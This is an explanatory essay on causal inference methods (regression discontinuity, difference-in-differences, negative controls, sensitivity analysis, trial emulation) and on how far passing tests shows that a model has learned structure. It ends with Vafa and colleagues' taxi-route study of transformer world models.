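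**Regression discontinuity** uses a rule with a sharp cut-off. In Wales, people born on or after 2 September 1933 became eligible for a shingles vaccine under a programme that began in 2013, while people born earlier never did. *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia* (Eyting, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to study whether the vaccine prevents dementia. People born a week apart are unlikely to differ much in other ways, but the share who got the vaccine jumped from 0.01 per cent just before the cut-off to 47.2 per cent just after it.

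The researchers estimated how the risk of dementia varied with date of birth on each side of the cut-off and measured the jump between the two sides. Eligibility reduced the chance of a new dementia diagnosis over seven years by 1.3 percentage points. To estimate the effect of the vaccine itself, they used eligibility as an instrumental variable. Dividing 1.3 by 0.472, the increase in the proportion vaccinated due to eligibility, gives a reduction of about 2.8 points. Their estimate, from a narrower range of birth dates, was 3.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.6 to 7.1).

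The method assumes that nothing else affecting dementia changes abruptly at the cut-off. Another health programme that used the same birth date would break this assumption. The estimate also applies mainly to people aged 79 to 80, and to the live vaccine Wales used at the time.

Researchers using **difference-in-differences** compare changes instead of levels. If employment rises by 5 points in a town with a new training scheme and by 2 points in a town without one, they credit the scheme with the other 3 points. The towns can start at different levels, but the method assumes that employment would have changed by the same amount in both without the scheme. Similar trends in earlier years make this assumption more believable but can't prove it.

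Eyting and colleagues also used a version of this method. People born just before and just after 2 September might differ every year, perhaps because of when they started school. So they compared the jump in 1933 with the jumps at the same date in earlier birth years, assuming that the 1933 jump would have been the same size as the others without the vaccine. This gave a reduction in dementia of 3.1 points, close to their original estimate.

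### Checking the assumptions

Researchers can't test these assumptions directly, but they can test some of the consequences, for example by looking for an effect where there shouldn't be one. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) defines a negative-control outcome as one that the treatment doesn't cause but that is subject to the same biases as the outcome of interest. Economists call a similar check a placebo test, and often use an outcome from before the treatment began.

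In the Welsh study, the researchers repeated their analysis for other common causes of illness and death and generally found no effect. Another health programme with the same cut-off would probably have affected some of these. They also found no effect on dementia when they moved the cut-off to 2 September in other years. Finally, they found that the vaccine reduced shingles by 37 per cent, which is similar to the results of earlier trials.

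A negative control is useful only if it shares the bias researchers are worried about. To detect the problem with frailty in the drug example, they would need an outcome that frailty affects and the drug doesn't. *Negative controls* warns that even then the result can mislead, because two biases may cancel out and hide confounding, or an unexpected association may come from measurement error rather than confounding.

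Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) recounts the classic case, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues' argument about smoking. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. A confounder that explained all of this difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found such a factor, so Cornfield and colleagues argued that confounding alone could not account for the association.

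*Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) gives a stricter condition. If a factor is *a* times as common among treated people as among untreated people, and makes the outcome *b* times as likely, it can account for a risk ratio of at most *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1). With *a* = 5.5 and *b* = 3.1, the limit is 2.24, so the factor couldn't explain a risk ratio of 3.

The E-value is the smallest strength that would be enough to explain the whole association if *a* and *b* were equal. For a ninefold risk it is about 17.5. In the drug example, severe patients recovered 1.67 times as often with the drug, which gives an E-value of only 2.7. Good general fitness could be 2.7 times as common among the treated patients and make recovery 2.7 times as likely, so this result is much less secure. Researchers still have to judge whether a factor of the required strength is likely to exist. *A First Course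 in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the E-value works best for yes-or-no outcomes.

### LaLonde's test

In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde tested the substitutes against a real experiment. The National Supported Work programme gave training and help finding a job to Americans with very poor employment prospects. It had chosen participants at random from a larger group, so the people not chosen made a proper control group. The programme raised men's annual earnings by $886 and women's by $851.

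LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys and tried to recover the experimental answers using the standard methods of the time. The men in the surveys were very different from the trainees. In 1975, before the programme, they earned on average about $19,000 in one survey and $14,000 in the other, while the trainees earned about $3,000. The table gives some of his estimates for men, reprinted by Imbens and Xu, to compare with the experimental answer of $886.

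| Method | Panel Study of Income Dynamics | Current Population Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference in 1978 earnings | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Difference-in-differences | $425 | $1,714 |
| Difference-in-differences, adjusted for age | −$749 | $195 |
| Adjustment for all available characteristics | −$1,228 | −$805 |

Difference-in-differences removed most of the error, but its estimate was half the right answer with one survey and twice that answer with the other. Its assumption was doubtful here, because people often join training programmes after a temporary fall in earnings that would have partly reversed anyway. Without the experiment, LaLonde would have had no good way to choose between the estimates, and tests of how well each model fitted the data were little help.

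In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results using propensity scores. They used a smaller group of male trainees whose 1974 earnings were known, for whom the experimental effect was $1,794. Imbens and Xu tried a range of newer methods on the same group. With the Current Population Survey, every method gave a positive effect, and several came close to $1,794. With the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. Limiting that comparison to similar people brought the estimates closer together, but they were now negative, while the experiment gave $306 for the comparable group. The margins of error were large enough for chance to explain this gap.

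Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, estimating the programme's effect on earnings in 1975, before the training. The experimental data gave an effect close to zero, as they should. With the survey data, every method gave a large negative effect. This makes unconfoundedness hard to believe, though it doesn't prove that the main estimates were wrong, because those also adjusted for 1975 earnings, which the placebo test had to leave out. Imbens and Xu warn that the close matches may have given researchers false confidence. They also applied the newer methods to LaLonde's original group of men and got mostly negative effects.

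### Repeating drug trials with insurance records

LaLonde studied one programme, whereas the RCT-DUPLICATE project compared the two kinds of evidence across 32 drug trials, 30 of them already complete. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes how the team copied each trial's design as closely as it could using American insurance claims. The team chose trials whose patients, treatments and outcomes it could identify in the claims. It registered each analysis plan in advance, then matched patients starting one drug with similar patients starting another, using propensity scores based on more than 100 characteristics.

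Matching often brought the estimates from insurance records much closer to the trial results. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, patients taking the drug had 13 per cent fewer cardiovascular events. The reduction estimated from insurance records was 43 per cent before matching and 18 per cent afterwards. But in ROCKET AF, a trial of a blood thinner, matching moved the estimated reduction from 24 to 30 per cent, further from the trial's 21 per cent.

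*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 such comparisons from 49 studies, including many from RCT-DUPLICATE. The table gives the results of both projects. "Close copies" are emulations that reproduced the main features of the trial's design.

| Comparisons | Correlation with trial results | Estimate within the trial's confidence interval | Difference small enough to be chance |
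|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all 32 | 0.82 | 66% | 75% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, 16 close copies | 0.93 | 88% | 88% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, other 16 | 0.53 | 50% | 69% |
| Wang and colleagues, all 106 | 0.58 | 69% | 79% |
| Wang and colleagues, 62 close copies | 0.83 | 79% | 87% |

RCT-DUPLICATE also compared statistical significance, and found that 75 per cent of the pairs would have supported the same conclusion.

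Some of these measures are lenient when a trial is imprecise, because a wide range of estimates then counts as agreement. The trial CARMELINA found 2 per cent more events with the drug, while the insurance records showed 10 per cent fewer. The team counted this as agreement on all three yes-or-no measures because the trial's margin of error was wide. The choice of trials also affects how well the results match, since Wang and Schneeweiss deliberately chose ones that seemed possible to copy. On average, estimates from the 106 comparisons were only about 3 per cent below the trial results, but the estimate from a single study could be further off.

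The negative controls were a poor guide to which copies would agree with their trials. Of the 35 control outcomes in RCT-DUPLICATE, 83 per cent came out as expected. Five of the six unexpected results came from copies that agreed strongly with their trials. The copy of IMPACT, a lung-disease trial, had the largest disagreement but passed its negative control check.

### Different answers or different questions?

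A substitute for a trial can disagree with it without being biased. In the IMPACT trial, the treatment reduced flare-ups of lung disease by 15 per cent, while in the insurance records it appeared to increase them by 13 per cent. Many patients had to stop their existing treatment when the trial began, which may itself have caused flare-ups. The insurance records came from ordinary care, where patients wouldn't normally do this. The two studies may therefore have measured the effects of different changes in treatment.

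Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design differences explain variation in results*, tested this explanation on 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE. They found that three differences accounted for nearly all the disagreement beyond chance: patients starting treatment in hospital, patients having to stop an existing treatment, and drugs taking a long time to work. On their scale, where 1 means no more disagreement than expected by chance, accounting for these differences reduced the figure from 1.90 to 1.003.

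This is impressive, but they chose the three differences from ten candidates after the results were known, with only 29 pairs to fit. In the larger review, Wang and colleagues found no sign that stopping an existing treatment mattered. Their best set of three differences explained only about 10 per cent of the variation, although some of the rest would have been due to chance.

Analysing the records before the trial reports its results is a better safeguard against hindsight. RCT-DUPLICATE did this for two trials, and in both cases the analysis agreed with the trial on all three yes-or-no measures. But one trial's result was compatible with anything from 41 per cent fewer events to 179 per cent more, so almost any prediction would have counted as agreeing.

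The defence is much less convincing for LaLonde's results. His estimates concerned the same trainees, programme and earnings as the experiment, and only the comparison group differed. When the methods gave the wrong answer, it was mostly because the survey groups were a poor guide to what the trainees would have earned without the programme.

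## When does passing a test show that a model has learned structure?

Researchers test a fitted model's predictions to find out whether it has learned a mechanism. A pass can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how likely the model was to pass without learning the mechanism. Statisticians have argued about this kind of reasoning for about a century, and their standard example is R. A. Fisher's tea-tasting experiment.

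### Eight cups of tea

In 1935, the statistician Ronald Fisher described an experiment to test a woman's claim that she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. In *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), a reprint of his account, she tastes eight cups in random order. She knows that four had the milk first and has to pick them out.

There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways to choose four cups one after another. Each set of four can be chosen in 24 orders, so there are 1,680 / 24 = 70 sets. Someone who can't taste any difference therefore has a 1 in 70 chance (1.4 per cent) of choosing the right set.

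The null hypothesis is Fisher's name for the assumption that her answers are unrelated to the order of pouring. He asks how often she would do at least as well as she did if it were true. She would get a perfect score 1.4 per cent of the time, which is below the 5 per cent that experimenters usually allow. She would get at least three of the four right 17 times in 70, or 24 per cent of the time, so luck could easily explain a score of three. With only six cups, she would get even a perfect score by luck 1 time in 20.

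A perfect score in Fisher's tea-tasting experiment is evidence that the lady isn't guessing, but it doesn't show that she can taste whether the milk or the tea was poured first. Fisher imagines that all the cups with milk first also contain sugar. Anyone who could taste the sugar could then sort the cups into the right two groups, and would only have to guess which group had the milk first. The chance of a perfect score would rise from 1 in 70 to 1 in 2.

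The cups will also differ in thickness, temperature and strength, and Fisher thinks it is impossible to make them exactly alike. Choosing at random which cups get the milk first solves this problem, just as random assignment does for differences between patients. But it doesn't help if sugar always goes in with the milk. A random split between training and held-out data fails to expose shortcuts for the same reason.

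### Error rates and severity

Fisher's test has only one hypothesis. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson compared the null hypothesis with an alternative hypothesis, which let them distinguish two kinds of error. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a type II error is failing to reject a false one. The power of a test is its chance of rejecting a false null hypothesis.

Suppose a coin toss decides how to prepare each of the eight cups, and the woman passes if she gets at least seven right. If she were guessing, she would pass 3.5 per cent of the time. If she could tell the difference but got only 80 per cent of cups right, she would pass 50 per cent of the time, so failing would be weak evidence that she can't tell the difference. Requiring all eight would lower these chances to 0.4 per cent and 17 per cent. With 20 cups and a pass mark of 15, she would pass 2 per cent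 of the time by guessing and 80 per cent of the time if she could tell the difference that well.

These error rates describe how a test performs over many uses, but people usually want to know what one result shows. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, try to address this with the idea of a severe test. A claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and would very probably have agreed less well if the claim were false. For example, a student's high mark is evidence that she knows the material if students who don't know it hardly ever score that high.

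The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that evidence supports a theory only if it comes from a serious attempt to refute the theory. He valued theories that make risky predictions. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) uses an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl that shows why. One forecaster predicts that it will rain on exactly three days next month, and another predicts that it will rain only on the third, fourth and seventh. A 30-day month has about a billion possible patterns of wet and dry days, of which 4,060 fit the first forecast and one fits the second.

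The same result can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. Mayo gives the example of a water plant whose cooling system should discharge water at about 150°F, where 153°F or more would be an emergency. In the example, 100 readings average 152°F, with a standard error of 1 degree. If the true temperature were 150, the average would be below 152 about 98 per cent of the time, so the claim "hotter than 150" has passed a severe test. If the true temperature were 153, the average would be above 152 about 84 per cent of the time, so 152 is poor evidence for "hotter than 153". In the same way, a test may be severe for the claim that a model does better than guessing but not for the claim that it has learned structure.

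### The Bayesian alternative

Mayo and Spanos present severity as a measure of how well a test has probed a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. Bayesians want that probability. They start with the odds between two hypotheses and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. This ratio can favour the null hypothesis as well as count against it. *This Statement by Sir Ronald Fisher Will Shock You* quotes the Bayesian Harold Jeffreys's complaint that Fisher's procedure treats the null hypothesis like a coconut at a fair, there only for people to knock down.

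The main disagreement is about whether results that didn't happen should affect the conclusion. Suppose the woman gets nine cups right and three wrong, with her third mistake on the twelfth cup. If the plan was to stop after 12 cups, a guesser would do at least this well 7.3 per cent of the time, which misses the 5 per cent standard. If the plan was instead to stop at her third mistake, a guesser would get to at least 12 cups 3.3 per cent of the time, which meets it. A Bayesian who compares guessing with being right 80 per cent of the time gets a likelihood ratio of about 4.4 under either plan, because the ratio depends only on the answers she gave. Many Bayesians think it absurd that the woman's intentions about stopping should matter. Mayo's side thinks they matter because they affect how often the procedure would mislead.

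Van Dongen and his co-authors are Bayesians who think severity matters mainly when designing a test, because specific predictions make an extreme likelihood ratio more likely. They also object that Mayo's definition doesn't require anyone to name the rival claim. Seeing one white swan is enough to favour "90 per cent of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it hardly helps to decide between 90 and 75 per cent. This objection seems right for tests of AI models, where "it hasn't learned the structure" could mean many things. Whichever camp is right about stopping plans, someone designing such a test has to ask how likely a model using a particular shortcut would be to pass.

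### Structure against a shortcut

Suppose the network trained on the spring scale's logs has to predict the final reading for a new list of weights. It might use the structure by keeping a running total, or it might use a shortcut and add up every weight in the list, including those taken off. Only about 4 per cent of the lists in the training data include a removal.

Suppose a network that uses the structure gets 99 per cent of lists right. A network that uses the shortcut would get about 95 per cent of random held-out lists right. One correct answer on such a list therefore multiplies the odds that the network uses the structure rather than the shortcut by 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability that it uses the structure rises from 50 to 51 per cent.

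On a list with a removal, the shortcut would give the right answer only by accident, say with a probability of 0.05. A correct answer then multiplies the odds by 0.99 / 0.05, or about 20, which raises the probability from 50 to 95 per cent. It would take 73 correct answers in a row on random held-out lists to shift the odds as much.

A good test therefore focuses on cases where the rival explanations predict different results. Geirhos and colleagues created such cases by moving the stars and moons to new positions. Closing roads has the same effect when testing a model that gives directions.

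The factor of 20 applies only to these two hypotheses. A third possibility is that the network subtracts a weight only when the removal comes last in the list. If every removal in the test came last, a network using this rule would pass as easily as one keeping a running total. Moving some removals to the middle of the list would distinguish the two, but researchers would have to think of this possibility to know to test for it.

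### Baselines, leaked items and repeated tries

The probability of 0.05 was an assumption, but researchers can often measure it instead. They run the same test on a baseline that lacks the structure, such as a program that adds up every weight or a second network that can't see which weights came off. Such a baseline can score high, as it did on the image benchmarks where models could answer most of the questions without the images.

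Very simple baselines matter too. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) points out that when one answer is nearly always correct, a system that always gives it will do well without distinguishing any cases. Probes also need baselines, because a probe may itself learn to calculate a quantity that the network doesn't represent.

A model can also pass by recalling test items from its training data. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, some models scored much lower on problems published after their training data ended. Testing only on newer problems helps, though there may be too few of them for a precise score. Searching the training data for matching text is less reliable, because it misses paraphrases.

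Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, works out when a score is accurate even though every test item may have leaked. If the evaluator sees only the model's answers to those items, the score can be accurate only when a fairly small number of cases make up most of what the model will face. For example, many people will ask a transit company's chatbot the price of a monthly pass. They need the right answer, whether or not the chatbot memorised it, so Talwar thinks removing the question from the test would be a mistake.

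That reasoning works for measuring performance but not for testing for structure, because a memorised price is no evidence that the chatbot has learned how fares depend on zones or age.

When the cases are more varied, the evaluator needs fresh items or further questions for the model. Talwar shows that for some tasks, checking whether a model's answers are consistent with each other can make up for not having fresh correct answers. With the scale, an evaluator could join two lists and check that the model's prediction for the joined list equals the sum of its predictions for the two separate lists. This would catch many memorised answers, but a model that used the shortcut of adding every weight would also pass.

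Trying many tests also weakens the evidence. Fisher considers repeating the eight-cup test ten times. A guesser would get at least one perfect score 13 per cent of the time, and at least two less than 1 per cent of the time. Fisher warns that the calculation is worthless if the experimenter leaves out the unsuccessful attempts.

Suppose a researcher writes 20 different removal tests and reports only that the network passed at least one. If a network using the shortcut has a 5 per cent chance of passing each test, independently, it has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least one. A network using the structure would almost certainly pass at least one too, so the report multiplies the odds that the network uses the structure by only about 1.6, compared with 20 for passing a single test chosen in advance. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding on the tests in advance and reporting all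 the results.

### Why failure is ambiguous too

With the same numbers, a wrong answer on a removal list divides the odds in favour of structure by 95, because a network using the structure would fail with probability 0.01 and one using the shortcut would fail with probability 0.95. But 0.01 may be far too low. If an unfamiliar way of writing removals would make half of the networks that keep a running total fail, a wrong answer only cuts the odds roughly in half.

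The physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in the early twentieth century. He argued that no experiment tests a hypothesis by itself, because deriving a prediction requires further assumptions. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws and the known planets. They kept the laws and looked for another planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its calculated path, and some astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, but there wasn't one. Einstein's new theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit.

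Researchers testing a model also assume that it can read the format, that the input isn't too long and that the answer key is right. They can check some of these assumptions separately. For example, if the model handles lists without removals but fails on lists of the same length and format when one entry is a removal, neither the length nor the general format can explain the failure.

Another possible explanation is that the model has the relevant knowledge but can't always use it. In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about their language, from performance, what they actually say and understand. Performance also depends on memory and attention. Someone who knows how to multiply may still get 4,837 × 296 wrong in their head. Test scores measure performance, so a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks competence, and a high score can come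 from a lookup table.

This distinction is easy to abuse, because anyone can explain away any failure as a slip. A claim of hidden competence is worth considering only if it leads to predictions that could prove false. If the network keeps a running total but sometimes gets it wrong in long lists, its errors should increase with length and become rarer when it can write down the total at each step. If it instead adds every weight, including those removed, its errors should occur on lists with removals, and each wrong answer should be too high by exactly twice the weight removed.

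### What success would guarantee

No single test rules out every shortcut. Several recent theorems are about what would follow if an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, succeeded at an extremely wide range of tasks. Their measure of success is regret, which is how much worse an agent does on average than the best possible agent.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of interventions, its decisions alone are enough to work out an approximate causal model of its environment. The method varies the interventions and finds the point where the agent's decision changes.

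Suppose an agent bets on whether a fire alarm will ring, and a fire sets the alarm off with probability 0.8. The agent learns that someone will light a fire with probability *q*, and will otherwise disconnect the alarm. The alarm will therefore ring with probability 0.8*q*, and the best bet changes from "silent" to "ring" when *q* reaches 0.625. An observer who doesn't know the 0.8 can vary *q*, see where the agent switches, and calculate 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

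The observer's estimate is less exact if the agent is imperfect. If a correct bet earns one point and regret can reach 0.05 points, the agent might switch slightly too early or too late, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. In the general theorem, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, as long as the regret is small.

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

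- The agent does well under every mixture of simple interventions on all the relevant variables, including any hidden common causes, and knows which intervention has taken place.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that they could relax this.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The environment isn't one of a negligible set of exceptions, such as one where a variable affects how much the outcome varies but never its average.

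The first assumption is close to the conclusion, since an agent that responds well to every intervention must in some sense have the information about what interventions do. It is more surprising that the model recovered from a single kind of decision covers everything that affects the agent's success, including the effects of hidden variables on each other. The theorem also implies that no training method can guarantee this kind of robustness if the training data and the agent's built-in assumptions don't determine the causal structure.

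*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents whose actions do change their environment. It shows how to extract a transition model from their choices, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Suppose a robot presses a lift button that works with a probability of 0.7. It has to choose between getting the button to work at most *k* times in 100 presses and getting it to work more than *k* times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. A capable robot will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is well below 70 and "at most *k*" when *k* is well above 70, so the point where it switches reveals the probability.

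The theorem limits the error in the extracted probabilities. If the true probability is *P*, the agent can handle goals with up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, the error is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, goals with about 100 steps guarantee an error of no more than 0.07. Guaranteeing an error of no more than 0.01 would take nearly 4,700 steps.

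Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a purely short-sighted agent, whose goals all depend on what happens immediately after its first action, put no limits on what the transition probabilities could be, even if it acts perfectly. The agent only needs to know which action is more likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether two actions have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

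The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. Experiments also tested agents that broke the theorem's assumption about competence. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, but the models extracted from the agents still had a low average error. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a transition model, but not that the agent plans with one. An agent that has a good model but plans badly might also fail the tests, which is the problem of competence and performance again.

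Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can see only in part. It also uses simpler goals, which combine only two sequences of steps, whereas a goal such as "at most 70 times in 100" covers every order in which the successes could come.

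Nayebi requires low regret only on average over a set of tests. For example, if the better of two opposite bets wins 75 per cent of the time and an agent's regret is 2 per cent of the best possible result, the agent can choose the worse bet at most 3 per cent of the time. He also proves that if an agent's memory is the same after two histories that require opposite bets, it must do badly after at least one of those histories. So a network that can't tell apart two lists with different totals will lose some bets about the reading, provided the tests include bets that depend on the totals.

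Under Nayebi's assumptions, even a perfect agent's choices reveal only the effects of its actions and not individual counterfactuals.

Actual tests cover far less than these theorems require. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers infinitely many mixtures of interventions, and an agent could do well on every mixture anyone tries and badly on the rest. The 2025 proof uses a finite set of goals, but there are about 100,000 of them with only 20 states, 5 actions and goals of 50 steps. A researcher could try them all in a simulation, but not in a hospital or a city, where it isn't even possible to list all the states.

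An average is easier to establish, because researchers can estimate it from a random sample. If an agent makes no wrong choices on 300 tests drawn at random from a fixed set, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that it would make wrong choices on no more than about 1 per cent of the set. But like a held-out score, this result is weak evidence about rare cases. If only one list in a thousand includes a removal, a random sample of 300 lists has about a three in four chance of containing no removals.

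## Does a model that gives good directions have a map?

One way to build a navigation program is to survey every street and then search the map for a route. Another is to train a network on directions from past trips to predict the next turn. If the network learned the street map in the process, people could get a map of a city without surveying it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this happens. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains that they needed test cases "where we know what the world model is". Navigation is one, because the street map is known.

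### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them. Each route lists the start, the destination and the moves, such as "north, north-east, east". They made three sets of routes:

- shortest paths (2.9 million routes);
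- noisy shortest paths, which are the shortest after random changes to the street lengths that imitate traffic (31 million);
- random walks, which wander on the way (91 million).

They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each next move. The networks never saw a map.

All three models gave valid routes at least 96 per cent of the time for new pairs of start and destination. The shortest-path model found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. The next move it rated most likely was almost always legal, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activity with 91 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for an untrained network. The model had learned the map according to the tests researchers had mostly used until then.

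### A player that ignores the board

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect 4 to show why legal moves are weak evidence. Two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, and a move is legal if the column has room. Suppose there are 1,000 rows and a model picks columns at random, regardless of the board. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 per cent, of the possible boards. Any move the model picks on those boards is legal.

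To catch this model, a test has to use longer sequences of moves. Suppose column 3 holds 998 discs on one board and 990 on another. A single move in column 3 is legal on both boards, but three consecutive moves there are legal only on the second. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees that such a sequence exists for any two different states in a system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Under the theorem, states that allow exactly the same future sequences count as one state.

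### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. In a taxi ride, the state is the current intersection together with the destination.

The compression test uses two routes of the same length that lead to the same state, and so should allow the same continuations. The researchers sample 30 complete continuations from the model after the first route. They check whether the model also allows each one after the second route, meaning that it gives every move a probability above 1 per cent. If any move falls below that, the pair fails the test.

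The distinction test uses routes to two different states. Some sequences are legal from the first state but not from the second, and recall is the share of these that the model allows after the first route but not after the second. Precision is the share of the sequences the model allows after only the first route that are in fact legal from only the first state. The player that ignores the board would get a perfect score for compression and zero for distinction recall.

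| Training routes | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model's score of 0.50 for compression could result from rare errors, so it doesn't mean that the model confuses half of the intersections. If each continuation lasts 40 moves, a pair of routes involves 1,200 predictions. A model that got one prediction in 1,000 wrong, with each error independent of the others, would fail 70 per cent of pairs. When the researchers compared only the next move, the random-walk model scored 1.00.

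The shortest-path model's distinction scores are also hard to interpret. Many legal sequences of turns are inefficient, so a model trained on shortest paths should give them low probabilities, but doing so lowers its score.

### Detours

The detour test avoids that problem, because the model only has to complete a valid route. At each move, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with a random legal move. They made sure the taxi could still reach its destination within the length limit. The table shows the percentage of routes that were valid.

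| Chance of a detour at each move | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| 1% | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| 10% | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 74 |

The shortest-path training routes averaged about 38 moves. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each move, only about a third of routes that long would include a detour. The model's score fell by 30 points, so it seems to have failed on nearly every route with a detour. The random-walk model was much more robust, although its score fell to 51 per cent when the researchers used a 75 per cent chance of a detour and made every detour the legal move that the model rated least likely.

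These detours force the taxi off its route but don't change the streets. A closed road would be a harder test, because the model would also have to avoid that road for the rest of the trip.

### Othello and logic puzzles

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in two existing models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both nearly always made legal moves, but the championship model scored 0.00 for compression and the synthetic model scored 0.98. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed 5 per cent of games without an illegal move, compared with 97 per cent for the synthetic model. But the synthetic model also had far more training data. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) lists 132,588 championship games and 23,796,010 synthetic ones.

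They also gave language models puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored only 0.21 for compression, and the best score, from Qwen 1.5 (110B), was 0.53. The models tested date from early 2024, so these results are a poor guide to current models.

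### No map, or a map and a lost driver?

Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 routes from the random-walk taxi model and drew a street map that would make them valid. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route made an illegal move. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, they randomly changed moves in correct routes at the model's own error rate. This produced a map much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's picture of the city was incoherent, rather than accurate with occasional mistakes.

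The control rules out random slips but not systematic ones. A driver with a perfect map who is two streets away from where he thinks he is will also try impossible turns, and his mistakes won't look random. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the random-walk model often fails in this way. They located the taxi by comparing the model's activity with its average activity at each intersection. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, this was right at least 90 per cent of the time. They also trained probes to predict where each legal move would lead, which were right 89 per cent of the time at intersections they hadn't been trained on.

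The model represents intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. When the pattern for the true location is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may choose a move that is legal at that intersection but not at the true location. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns, so many of these mix-ups don't cause illegal moves.

Errors were most common in situations that the training routes rarely included. In rides like those in the training data, the taxi was still 20 or more moves from its destination after 60 moves in only 0.1 per cent of positions. When Beckmann and colleagues generated rides like those behind the reconstructed map, such positions made up 5.4 per cent of the total and accounted for 57 per cent of the illegal moves.

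Their results also show that a low compression score can mean the rest of the ride is difficult, even if the model has recognised that the two routes lead to the same place. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, the model's activity indicated the correct intersection after both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. In another experiment, they moved only the destination, and the score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest.

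Finally, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the true intersection after every move. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on the hardest detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent. This is good evidence that the model fails in some cases because it loses track of its location. But the researchers had to supply the true location, and about three quarters of the detour failures remained.

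The random-walk model encodes the states of its world well but doesn't always behave as if it does. The shortest-path model has much less of a map. The same way of reading its activity gave reliable locations for only 12.7 per cent of intersections, and the probes for where streets lead were right 23.5 per cent of the time. The 91 per cent that Vafa and colleagues reported isn't directly comparable, because it came from a trained probe and is an average over positions on test routes. The model did encode the rough direction of the destination, and editing this changed which way the taxi went. Encoding direction is part of having a map, but it doesn't explain how the model finds the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

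### Why varied routes helped

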